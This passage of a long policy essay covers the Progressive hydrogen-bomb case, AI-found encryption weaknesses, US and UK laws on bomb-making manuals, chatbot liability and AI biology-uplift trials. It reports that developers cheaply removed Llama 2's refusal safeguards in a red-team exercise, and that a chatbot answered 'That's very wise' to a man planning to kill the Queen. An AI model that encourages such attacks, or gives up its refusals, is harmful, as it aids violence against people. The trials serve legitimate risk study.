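Warren based the injunction of 26 March first on a factual finding that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb and absent from the public literature. Scattered sources had disclosed some of the article's other concepts, and various publications had suggested possible designs, but none had correctly described the type that the United States used.

Judge Warren then accepted much of the synthesis claim. He reasoned that even where the facts were public, Morland had needed skill to pick out the relevant information, ask the right questions and guess well. Warren compared this with the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Very few other readers of the magazine could have done the calculation from the same photograph.

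Warren saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. DeVolpi and colleagues had thought much the same when they read the draft, and believed Morland could attack secrecy with far fewer specifics. The magazine answered that the article needed the details to show that an outsider could find them.

Warren decided the matter on what he called the "disparity of risk". A mistaken injunction would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct it. A mistaken refusal could irreversibly "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This is a good reason to hold an article back for a few weeks while a court examines it, but an incomplete reason for a lasting ban. Let *p* be the added probability that publication leads to a nuclear catastrophe, *L* the harm of that catastrophe and *C* the harm of censorship. Stopping publication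 is worthwhile if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. Warren described *L* and *C* eloquently but never estimated *p*. If *L* is a million times *C*, any probability above one in a million is enough to justify a ban, and a court could use that standard to suppress many physics textbooks.

Warren was plainly reluctant to issue the injunction. He first offered both sides mediation by a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge, and the injunction took effect because at least one side did not accept.

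### Can harmless facts add up to a dangerous one?

The synthesis claim is true in at least some cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the open literature contains 20 ideas about how a weapon might work, and that the real design combines three of them. There are 1,140 ways to choose three ideas from 20. An article that names the right three contains no idea that wasn't already public, but its readers no longer have to consider the other 1,139 combinations. The selection is itself information, and people pay experts for it. AI systems can now attempt the same kind of selection for anyone who asks.

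The selection's value depends on whether the reader can trust it. DeVolpi and colleagues could not tell how closely Morland's diagrams matched a real warhead, or whether they showed a workable design. A foreign government would have had the same doubt, with 1,140 combinations to choose from and one amateur's opinion about which was right.

The lawsuit removed much of that doubt. Government witnesses asserted in public affidavits that Morland's description was essentially correct, if incomplete. DeVolpi and colleagues point out that no one, including them, could have deduced from public information that it was correct. To prove that the article was dangerous, the government had to confirm that it was right, and the confirmation was arguably more useful to a weapons programme than the article.

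The synthesis claim also has no obvious limit. Every review article combines scattered results, and every good one tells its readers which results to ignore. If that is enough to make public facts secret, the government can classify the work of any careful reader in a sensitive field. The claim is most defensible when the combined result is far more dangerous than its parts and the work of combining them is hard to repeat. Over the following months, it became clearer whether Morland's work was hard to repeat.

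### A weapon that needs an industry

Both sides agreed that the article was not a set of instructions for building a hydrogen bomb. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," Warren wrote, since it takes a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists. DeVolpi and colleagues noted that the article gave none of the sizes, proportions or precise shapes that a builder would need, and estimated that a country starting from it would have to spend many billions of dollars on development. Knoll compared the article to a magazine piece on how a car engine works, which does not enable readers to build a car.

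In marginal-risk terms, the chance of carrying out the plan was practically zero for everyone except a few governments. That answers the fear that a terrorist might use the article, but the U.S. government was concerned about states. Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends and get the bomb sooner. He observed that time can be critical in war, citing Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons, which came too late to change the outcome.

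DeVolpi and colleagues took the industrial point further, arguing that any country able to use the ideas would have physicists able to deduce them. Warren replied that capable people do overlook simple ideas. In the late 1930s, French physicists working on the nuclear chain reaction left a seemingly elementary step out of their equation, and no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb by 1979, some 26 years after the first American test, although many of the others may not have wanted one. DeVolpi and colleagues added that ordinary atomic bombs already offered most small countries more destruction than they could use.

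The need for factories and materials therefore greatly reduces the danger without eliminating it. A hint saves a state a year only if the missing idea is holding up the programme, and often the delay will come from building the factories and producing the materials instead. George Stanford, one of the four physicists, worried that the article might remove the bomb's mystique and prompt some government to start a programme it would not otherwise have begun. The argument about industry does not address that risk.

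### Reports on an open shelf

In May 1979 a researcher working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a weapons report from the 1950s on an open shelf in the library at Los Alamos. The government had declassified two such reports by mistake. Knoll read aloud the government's formal concession that one of them revealed all three concepts it called the essential secret of the bomb. The government also conceded that a competent scientist who had read that report would gain nothing significant from Morland's article. Knoll said the report had been on the public shelves for at least three years.

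Joe Manning, a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter, spent one week in public libraries and then published articles on how the hydrogen bomb works. The magazine asked the judge to lift the injunction because the information was now public.

Warren (1979) refused in a second opinion under the same case name, dated 15 June. Following an earlier appeals court ruling, he held that classified information enters the public domain only when the government officially discloses it, and that accidental declassification does not count. Nobody could say whether foreign scientists or spies had read the reports, so he would not assume that they had. He found the newspaper and magazine articles too vague and speculative, writing that mentioning many concepts that may or may not matter is very different from specifying the three that do.

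His reasoning about the newspapers is sound, and it is the same point about selection. His treatment of the library reports is much weaker. An official document on a library shelf has the precision and authority he found lacking in the press, and a foreign agent could use a photocopy of it whether or not the law considered it public. Knoll said the Los Alamos librarian remembered the American researcher so well because he wasn't a foreigner. If that is true, foreigners were already using the library, and the concession about the report left the injunction with little to protect.

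Still, Warren's caution has some merit. A national magazine with diagrams on its cover will be read, while a report can sit unread for years among thousands of others. The government argued that readers would need Morland's article to understand one of the two reports, but it had conceded that a competent scientist who had read the other would not need the article.

### How the restriction collapsed

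The injunction bound only the magazine, its editors and Morland. DeVolpi and colleagues wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that the government's own affidavits had breached security. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but a student newspaper in Berkeley printed it. In all, seven newspapers printed the letter, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University.

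Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, had been running a contest as a hobby, to be won by the first person whose hydrogen bomb design the government classified. He described his own design in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. The department classified that too and obtained a court order against the Berkeley newspaper, but the *Madison Press Connection* published the letter on 16 September 1979. The government then dropped the case, saying the letter had revealed the secret. The appeals court vacated the injunction, and Morland's article appeared unaltered in the November issue. A year later the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

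Morland thought Hansen's letter contained obvious errors, and he was surprised that the government dropped its case because of it. The timing suggests the government had other motives. The appeals court had just heard the case, the press had turned against the government, and dropping the case avoided a ruling that might have struck down the born-secret doctrine.

Manning and Hansen showed that other amateurs could assemble something similar, but not how easily they would have done it without the lawsuit. By then it was widely known that the secret could be found in public sources, and Hansen drew on a newspaper report about the Los Alamos documents. The case had given many people across the country a reason to look and a fair idea of where, an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

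Morland also learned from the case. His published article contained important mistakes, which he corrected in a page of corrections a month later, largely using court papers and other documents that came out because of the case. *The Progressive* remarked in its November issue that the attempt to suppress the article had disclosed far more technical information than the article did.

The doctrine survived because no higher court ruled on it. The National Security Archive's *Hydrogen Bomb Physicist's Book Runs Afoul of Energy Department* (2015) describes a similar dispute over a history by Kenneth Ford, who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb. Department reviewers said the book contained Restricted Data. Ford said every technical detail in it came from public sources.

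### Code-breaking research in December 2026

A restriction is more likely to work before the information gets out, as in a dispute over AI and encryption that became public in December 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at two companies separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, according to a joint statement of 5 December by Anthropic and OpenAI (2026). The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

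Sources disagree about what the government asked for. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked AI companies to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (Democracy Now!, 2026) describes a directive from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, that would also cut academic researchers off from AI tools for studying encryption. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause. The joint statement announces no pause, but it promises stronger safeguards to keep the companies' models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

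Democracy Now! says it is unclear what authority the NSA has to impose such limits, whereas in 1979 Warren could rely on a specific statute, the Atomic Energy Act. An informal request is also harder to contest than an injunction, because there is no order to appeal.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure, so that people have time to assess a weakness and protect themselves, but opposes slowing the research. The word "pause" conflates the two. She opposes slowing research because people come to trust cryptography when it survives attack, and because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

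Her case for careful disclosure is strong. The delay has a purpose, since the weaknesses will matter less once banks, governments and companies have moved to the newer standards, and nobody has to recall copies from libraries. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Keeping Morland's article secret had no such end point, because no repair could have made a hydrogen bomb harmless. The case for withholding is weaker when nothing in use is at risk. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a simplified version of a common cipher, neither of which affected any system in use.

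The case for stopping the research is harder to make. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a third laboratory, perhaps in another country, could well find them too, and defenders who had stopped looking would have less warning. The best argument for stopping is that it would leave fewer findings to steal. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work. The risk of theft is a reason to guard the findings closely, and perhaps to limit how far researchers develop a weakness into a working attack once they know enough to warn people about it.

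## Bomb-making manuals and the laws against them

A description of a hydrogen bomb has practical use only for a government with a large industry, but one person can build a conventional bomb from written instructions. By the 1990s, such instructions were easy to buy, borrow or download. The court had stopped *The Progressive* before it could publish, but lawmakers in the United States and Britain did not try to block bomb-making instructions in advance. US federal law punishes people who supply bomb-making information for use in a crime, and British law can also punish people for merely having it.

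### What the Justice Department found

In April 1995 a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City. Within hours, someone had posted directions for a similar bomb on the internet. Congress considered banning the spread of such information, but first asked the Attorney General to study the subject. The US Department of Justice (1997) delivered its report in April 1997.

A cursory search of the Library of Congress found at least 50 publications largely about making bombs and other weapons, all available to any reader. The FBI's explosives unit had a collection of 48 "underground" titles, all easy to buy. Other texts useful for making bombs were written for innocent purposes, such as military training, road building and, in a 1918 guide, clearing rocks from farmland. A member of the study team also found more than 110 bomb-making texts through a single website.

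A suspect in a case in Topeka, Kansas, admitted building a bomb from an article in the August 1993 issue of *Reader's Digest*. The article described the hunt for the man who had killed a federal judge, Robert Vance, with a mail bomb, and it included details of the device. A law strict enough to keep this information from the suspect would have had to censor ordinary crime reporting.

The department applied the availability argument to its own report, listing the titles of many manuals and reasoning that they were already so easy to find that naming them would add no risk. It did not vouch for their accuracy, and a beginner could not easily tell which instructions were sound. In one online discussion group, a user complained that a recipe posted there had nearly blown their arms off.

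### Did the manuals lead to bombings?

Investigators often found that bombers had manuals. Between 1985 and June 1996, they recovered bomb-making literature that came from the internet while investigating at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings. People connected with the 1993 World Trade Center bombing had manuals copied from American books.

Owning a manual doesn't prove that someone used it, but in some cases the link was clearer. In 1995 three people in Oklahoma began making a bomb from a manual, intending to destroy the offices of a Jewish or a civil rights organisation, and the FBI arrested them before they could use the bomb. Members of a Minnesota tax-protest group learned to make a deadly poison from a mail-order pamphlet. Two Massachusetts boys, aged 11 and 14, were badly burned when they tried instructions from the internet on a kitchen stove.

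These cases show that some offenders relied on published instructions, but not how many attacks would have failed without them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people in a country own a bomb manual, including 40 of its 50 bombers. Then 80% of bombers own a manual, but only one owner in 2,500 is a bomber. If 30 of the 40 could have learned the same thing from a friend or in the army, removing every manual would stop at most ten of them.

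The FBI found in a survey that bombing incidents in the United States had increased almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but it did not look for a link with manuals. The department acknowledged that it had no empirical data on what share of the increase, if any, was due to easier access to instructions. Based on their cases, the FBI and the federal firearms bureau still expected manuals to keep playing a significant role.

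### What the First Amendment allows

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment allows a government to punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A book almost never meets that test, however violent its opinions, because it may sit on a shelf for years.

The government worried mainly about the manuals' instructions rather than their opinions, but the Constitution protects instructions too. Courts had repeatedly refused to hold publishers liable for true, lawfully obtained information, even when the publishers could foresee that some reader would misuse it. The Supreme Court had also held that punishing publication serves no meaningful public interest once the information is public, which is a legal version of the availability argument. Congress was not going to ban encyclopedias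 and industrial handbooks, so the information would stay public, and the department concluded that a general ban on bomb manuals would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

However, the department rejected that argument where someone helps with a particular crime. In its example, an architecture professor may lawfully show students a bank's blueprint, but someone who gives the blueprint to robbers to help them is an accomplice if the robbery takes place, even if the blueprint came from a textbook, city hall or a newspaper. The information is equally public in both cases, so the second person is guilty because of the purpose of the help.

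Federal law already covered some of this, but it had gaps. Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime, and aiding and abetting requires that the crime take place and that the helper want it to succeed. A bookseller who didn't care whether a bombing happened could therefore escape both charges after selling a manual to a customer who had said he was planning one.

### From the Feinstein proposal to 18 U.S.C. 842(p)

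Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed in June 1995 to make it a crime to teach people to make explosives, or to distribute information about making them, if the person doing so "intends or knows" that someone will likely use it for a crime.

The Justice Department saw two faults in the wording. It might cover an encyclopedia publisher, who knows in a general way that a few readers will misuse the book. It might also fail to cover the indifferent bookseller, because courts usually say that someone "knows" about a future event only if it is practically certain, and a customer who announces a bombing may never carry it out. The department's solution was to ask what the supplier knows about a particular person's present intention, since a bookseller can know that a customer intends a bombing without being sure it will happen.

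The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) traces the proposal's slow progress. The Senate approved it in 1995, but negotiators from the two houses replaced it with the order for a study. The Senate added it to defence bills in 1996 and 1997, but negotiators removed it both times. In 1998 it was part of a bill that did not become law. In 1999 supporters attached a version based on the department's advice to a bill for the relief of the Kerr-McGee Corporation, and both houses passed it with little comment.

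The result is section 842(p) of title 18 of the United States Code. It covers teaching or demonstrating how to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, and distributing information on the subject. A person who does any of these things can be guilty by either of two routes:

- **Intent:** the person intends that the information be used for a federal crime of violence.
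- **Knowledge:** the person gives the information to someone, knowing that this recipient intends to use it for such a crime.

The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, and prosecutors don't have to show that an attack took place.

General publication normally remains lawful because the publisher of a chemistry book neither wants readers to bomb anyone nor knows which of them might. The department drew the line there because a publisher who had to avoid every risk of misuse could publish nothing, while a bookseller can turn away a customer who admits to planning a bombing and still sell to everyone else. In the terms of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, requiring the bookseller to refuse that sale is far better targeted than requiring the publisher to avoid every risk.

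The intent route can apply to a publisher who wants to help criminals, even if the publisher has never met the readers. The department thought this constitutional but expected such a purpose to be difficult to prove.

### The publisher of a murder manual

A lawsuit over three murders in Maryland tested that point. James Perry, a contract killer, committed them after buying a manual on killing for hire from Paladin Enterprises, a mail-order publisher, and he followed many of its instructions. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for helping him.

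Paladin argued that the First Amendment protected it whatever its intentions had been. To get a ruling on that question, it agreed that the court could assume Paladin had not known that Perry planned a crime but had intended criminals to use its books to plan and carry out murders. A federal judge ruled for Paladin in 1996. The Justice Department, whose report appeared while the appeal was pending, thought the judge was wrong to treat intent as irrelevant.

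In November 1997, the appeals court in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* allowed the relatives' lawsuit to go ahead. Paladin settled in 1999, before a trial on whether it was liable, and stopped selling the book.

The ruling established that a publisher can be sued for deliberately helping murderers, even through a book on general sale. But it has limited reach, since few publishers will concede that intent. Paladin itself said its customers included crime novelists, police officers and people who merely fantasised about crime. Without a concession, relatives would have to prove intent from other evidence, such as advertising aimed at criminals or a business that depended on selling to them. Intent would be much harder to prove against a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot to hundreds of millions of people.

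### Section 58: a law against having the information

Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 applies to readers of bomb-making manuals as well as suppliers. It is an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone "committing or preparing an act of terrorism". The Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019 extended the offence to viewing such material online, even without saving it. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

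Prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant had a terrorist purpose, and the Act makes no exception for freely available information. The courts have narrowed it to information that is, by its nature, designed to give practical help to a terrorist, so a train timetable doesn't count, even though a terrorist might well use one.

A defendant who had a "reasonable excuse" can avoid conviction. The Act mentions journalism, academic research, and cases where the person had no reason to think the document contained such information, but other excuses are possible. Once a defendant has produced some evidence of an excuse, the prosecution must disprove it.

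The table compares the two offences. Other laws may also apply to the same people.

| Person | US: section 842(p) | UK: section 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher of an encyclopedia that explains how explosives work | Not guilty | Not guilty, because the entry isn't designed to help terrorists |
| Bookseller who supplies a bomb manual to a customer who has announced an attack | Guilty | Guilty of possessing the manual, without a reasonable excuse |
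| Teenager who downloads a bomb manual out of curiosity | Not guilty | Guilty, unless the court accepts the excuse |
| Journalist who downloads the manual for an article | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Whether a defendant is convicted can depend heavily on the excuse. Axel Rudakubana, who killed three children in an attack on a dance class in the English town of Southport in July 2024, pleaded guilty under section 58 to possessing an Al Qaeda training manual. In October 2017 a Birmingham jury acquitted a former student who had fought against Islamic State alongside Kurdish forces in Syria. Police had found part of a well-known bomb-making manual in his room. He said he had printed it for a role-playing game at a university society, and that it was freely available online.

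The main criticism of section 58 is that it makes terrorist offenders of people who are not terrorists. *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026) is the latest annual report by Jonathan Hall, a barrister who independently reviews terrorism laws for the British government. Hall points out that even Rudakubana's attack was not terrorism in the legal sense, which requires a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. He sees a risk of "cognitive dissonance" when terrorism law is used to convict people who are not terrorists. He also notes that some defendants hoard violent material for reasons that may have more to do with autism than with any cause.

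Lawmakers can also extend offences of this type to other kinds of crime. Hall describes a border security bill that adapted the offence of possessing useful information to target organised immigration crime. He warns that powers Parliament grants because of an exceptional threat may become normal for general crime.

Supporters can answer that the British law lets the police act before anyone has chosen a target. It also removes the need to prove what a suspect intended, which is often impossible until it is too late. These are real advantages, but innocent readers must rely on prosecutors to be sensible and on courts to believe their explanations.

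### Has either law reduced attacks?

There is no good evidence that either law has reduced attacks. The Justice Department couldn't measure how much harm the manuals had done, so there was no baseline for measuring any improvement. The arrests, charges and sentences counted in Hall's reports show how much the authorities use the law, but not how many attacks it prevents.

In 2024, prosecutors in England and Wales brought terrorism-related cases against 86 people, the joint highest total on record, and eight of those cases mainly concerned terrorist manuals. If all eight defendants went to prison, and each had a 1% chance of otherwise carrying out an attack, prosecutions at that rate would prevent about one attack every 12 years. If the chance was 25%, they would prevent two a year. Both percentages are invented, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

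Great Britain has had few completed terrorist attacks recently. Hall counts two in 2023 and one in 2024, excluding an alleged attack on an arms company still before the courts. All three attackers used knives, which require no manual. Hall attributes Britain's relative safety to strict gun laws and its separation from the European continent. Since 2023 Britain has also placed new obligations on businesses that sell poisons and the ingredients of explosives. Any of these factors, or good police work, could explain a fall in bombings.

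Rudakubana's case shows the limits of a possession law. He had the manual before the attack, but the police could not use the law against him until they found it. Such a law can prevent an attack only if the risk of punishment deters people or investigators find the material in time.

### Who is guilty when a machine answers?

Both laws depend on what a person does or thinks, and a chatbot is not a person. *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) sets out the principle that when AI generates words or images, "the computer is not in the dock". Someone has to identify a responsible human, who could be the user or somebody involved in making the system.

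British law is clearer about the user. Hall concludes that section 58 covers information obtained from a chatbot as well as downloaded manuals, so a user who saves practical advice on carrying out an attack may commit an offence even without planning an attack. If the user does intend an attack, asking for help can be part of the separate crime of preparing for terrorism. Section 842(p), by contrast, does not address a person who only receives information.

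Hall nevertheless thinks chatbots may reduce the number of prosecutions under section 58. Someone who can ask a chatbot whenever they need help has less reason to keep a manual. The police have usually found manuals on shelves and hard drives, but the most revealing evidence may now be a chatbot conversation stored on a company's computers.

#### The developer in the United States

Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a plan to bomb an office and asks for instructions, and the chatbot supplies them. A bookseller who did the same would be guilty under section 842(p) because he knew what the customer intended. The Congressional Research Service notes that the section applies to "any person", including companies. But the company must also know what the user intends, and perhaps none of its employees has read the conversation.

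The Justice Department thought it should be enough for a supplier to be aware of a "high probability" that the recipient intended to commit a crime. An employee who reads a conversation after an automatic warning and knowingly lets the chatbot keep helping might meet that standard. The case is much weaker if no employee reads the conversation. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a company can say it had no practical way to read millions of conversations. The law therefore discourages developers from reviewing conversations, because a review that can prevent harm can also give the company the knowledge that makes it guilty.

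Intent would be even harder for a prosecutor to prove, because a developer who trains a chatbot to refuse such requests plainly doesn't want it to help bombers. Civil lawsuits against chatbot makers, including litigation over the shooting at Florida State University, can instead allege negligence, which requires neither intent nor actual knowledge.

The department's reasoning is more useful here than the statute it led to. The department protected general publication because a publisher can't withhold a page from one dangerous reader without withholding it from everyone. A chatbot writes a separate answer for each user, so it can refuse a user who says they are planning a bombing. The main reason for exempting encyclopedias therefore doesn't apply to that user's request, even if the instructions are in a library. It still applies when a user gives no sign of a criminal purpose.

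#### The developer in Britain

Hall would not hold the makers of general-purpose models criminally responsible for terrorism merely because their safeguards were inadequate. He considers their conduct too remote from the eventual harm, like that of a knife manufacturer. He also asks whether a developer who learns of misuse has a legal duty to stop it. Under an English precedent about a man who started a fire with a dropped cigarette, people who create a danger must try to counteract it. No court has extended this duty to software that produces words, and Hall finds it "highly doubtful" that one would.

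The comparison with knives is fair for a developer who learns about misuse only from the news. It is weaker for a developer whose own system has flagged a particular user, because that developer can cut off the user's access partway through a crime, which a knife manufacturer can't do. Hall's argument is about criminal liability for terrorism, though, and he leaves room for regulation and civil liability.

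British law is much stricter about models adapted to help terrorists. Hall believes that such a model can count as information under section 58, so possessing a copy could be an offence even before anyone has used it. Anyone who creates or shares such a model to help an attacker may also be guilty of preparing terrorism or assisting a crime. The law is less clear about using an adapted model over the internet, because the user doesn't possess the whole program.

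The law has a larger gap when a chatbot encourages an attack. Before Jaswant Singh Chail took a crossbow to Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen, he told a chatbot his purpose, and it replied, "That's very wise". A human friend who encouraged an assassination could be prosecuted, but Hall explains that a private exchange between one person and a machine creates no encouragement offence. As of July 2025, Chail's was the only case Hall knew of in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed planning an attack.

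Hall considered a new offence of making or supplying a chatbot designed for terrorist purposes, modelled on the existing ban on hacking tools. He thought it would be very difficult to prove that a chatbot was designed to produce the narrow range of material that terrorism law forbids. He preferred an offence covering programs designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality. The Home Secretary presented the government's response to Parliament on 11 December 2025 in *Terrorism Legislation* (Mahmood, 2025). By April 2026, Hall had reported that the government had agreed to consider new racial hatred legislation covering people who create and spread specially trained terrorist chatbots.

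That offence would not cover an ordinary chatbot whose safeguards fail and which gives a would-be bomber instructions. Hall is cautious because criminal liability could drive researchers and investors away from Britain, and because many developers are abroad, where British police can't reach them. He thinks existing terrorism law is adequate when someone intends AI to be used in an attack. When only the user has that intention, the criminal law punishes the user, and any duty on the developer to make the chatbot refuse has to come from outside the criminal law.

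## Trials that compare chatbots with ordinary internet search

The Justice Department could not tell how many bombings would have failed without published manuals, because nobody had compared people who used the manuals with similar people who did not. Researchers can make that comparison for AI systems, measuring uplift by giving one group a chatbot and the internet, giving another only the internet, and setting both the same task. The best-known trials are in biology, where much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers and a successful attack could kill very many people.

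### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

One much-disputed early exercise had no internet-only group. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes an event at MIT where 17 people tried to learn how someone could obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, which killed 50 to 100 million people. Scientists had rebuilt the virus in 2005 and published its genetic sequence. The organisers chose it partly because people today have some immunity to it, so it probably would not spread again.

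The participants questioned two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. One kept its safeguards. Outside developers had altered the other for about $200 to stop it refusing requests, and the organisers had trained it further on published virology papers. Each participant played a terrorist who stated their purpose openly. The version with safeguards almost always refused to help, while the altered version almost always tried. Nobody found everything they needed within one to three hours, though one person came very close. The organisers, who could recognise and ignore the model's mistakes, got all the key information from the altered version in less than an hour.

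Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing more capable models for download would spread the ability to acquire pandemic viruses, however good the models' safeguards were. Critics replied that all the information was already online, and Gopal and colleagues concede that public sources contain enough to map out several routes to the virus. The exercise showed that people can cheaply strip the safeguards from a downloadable model. It could not show that the model helped people more than internet search would, because nobody attempted the same task with only a search engine. The extra training on virology papers did not appreciably improve the model's answers.

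RAND, an American research institute, tested whether AI helped people plan a biological attack more than the internet alone. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest organised 12 teams of three researchers, who played groups such as a doomsday cult or a terrorist faction and planned an attack on paper. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the work. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two also had one of two AI models from the summer of 2023. Three extra teams, whose members had different backgrounds, also used AI.

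Four experts in biology and four in security scored every plan from 1 to 9, once for biological feasibility and once for operational feasibility. The overall score was the geometric mean, the square root of the two scores' product. With this method, a high score on one measure offsets less of a very low score on the other than it would in an ordinary average. A plan that scored 9 for biology and 1 for operations got 3 overall instead of 5.

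Teams with AI did not produce significantly better plans than teams with only the internet. The models gave some worrying answers, but these generally mirrored information readily available online. These findings supported the availability argument. But "no significant difference" means only that chance could easily have produced the gap, and with four internet-only teams, a real advantage would have been hard to detect. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences in the teams' skills and approach probably mattered much more than access to AI. Most teams were also supposed to include someone with biology experience, so the result is weak evidence about novices.

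OpenAI also found no significant effect in its own trial. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) pointed out that the result would have been significant if the researchers had not applied a statistical correction. Such corrections reduce the risk of false positives but make real effects easier to miss.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

These early exercises tested only what people could find out or plan. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI helps people do the laboratory work. The results are in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

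The organisers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates and about half from biological subjects. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so the filters can't explain a weak result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped to pay for the trial but had no authority over its design.

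Participants worked alone, with low-risk materials, on five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it. Participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

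The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that can't replicate by itself. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the table, the ratio is the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, so 1 means no difference. The 95% interval is the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data.

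| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using pipettes accurately (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

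Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The difference for growing cells came closest to significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without it, and that difference is significant. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons, which raises the odds that one difference will look significant by chance. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

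AI seems to have helped people get further even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the steps follow one another and a group that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. After the trial, they decided to combine all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The range was 0.74 to 2.62, which again includes no effect.

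#### How much the trial rules out

The organisers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. So few people finished that one or two lucky participants could change the result. If two more people had succeeded with AI and one fewer without it, the rates would have been 7.8% with AI and 5.3% without, and AI would have appeared to help.

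Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with so few successes had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them. The result is more informative about the absolute gain. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, so the 15-point gain that the forecasters predicted is very unlikely, but a doubling from about 6% to 12% remains possible.

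The organisers also removed some of the obstacles an attacker would face. They provided a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous project. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks.

#### The Los Alamos pilot

A much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory had a result more favourable to AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to put a gene into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Even if AI made no difference, groups this small would produce a result at least that favourable to AI by chance about one time in four.

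After a second attempt, four of the five people with ChatGPT had succeeded. The paper gives the other group's total as three, but the successes it describes across the two attempts add up to two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the work mainly as a test of how to run such trials. It is too small to confirm or contradict the Active Site result.

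### Biology at a computer

Trials of work that needs no laboratory have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight tests. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with AI or without. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours, and people using AI could compare answers from several models.

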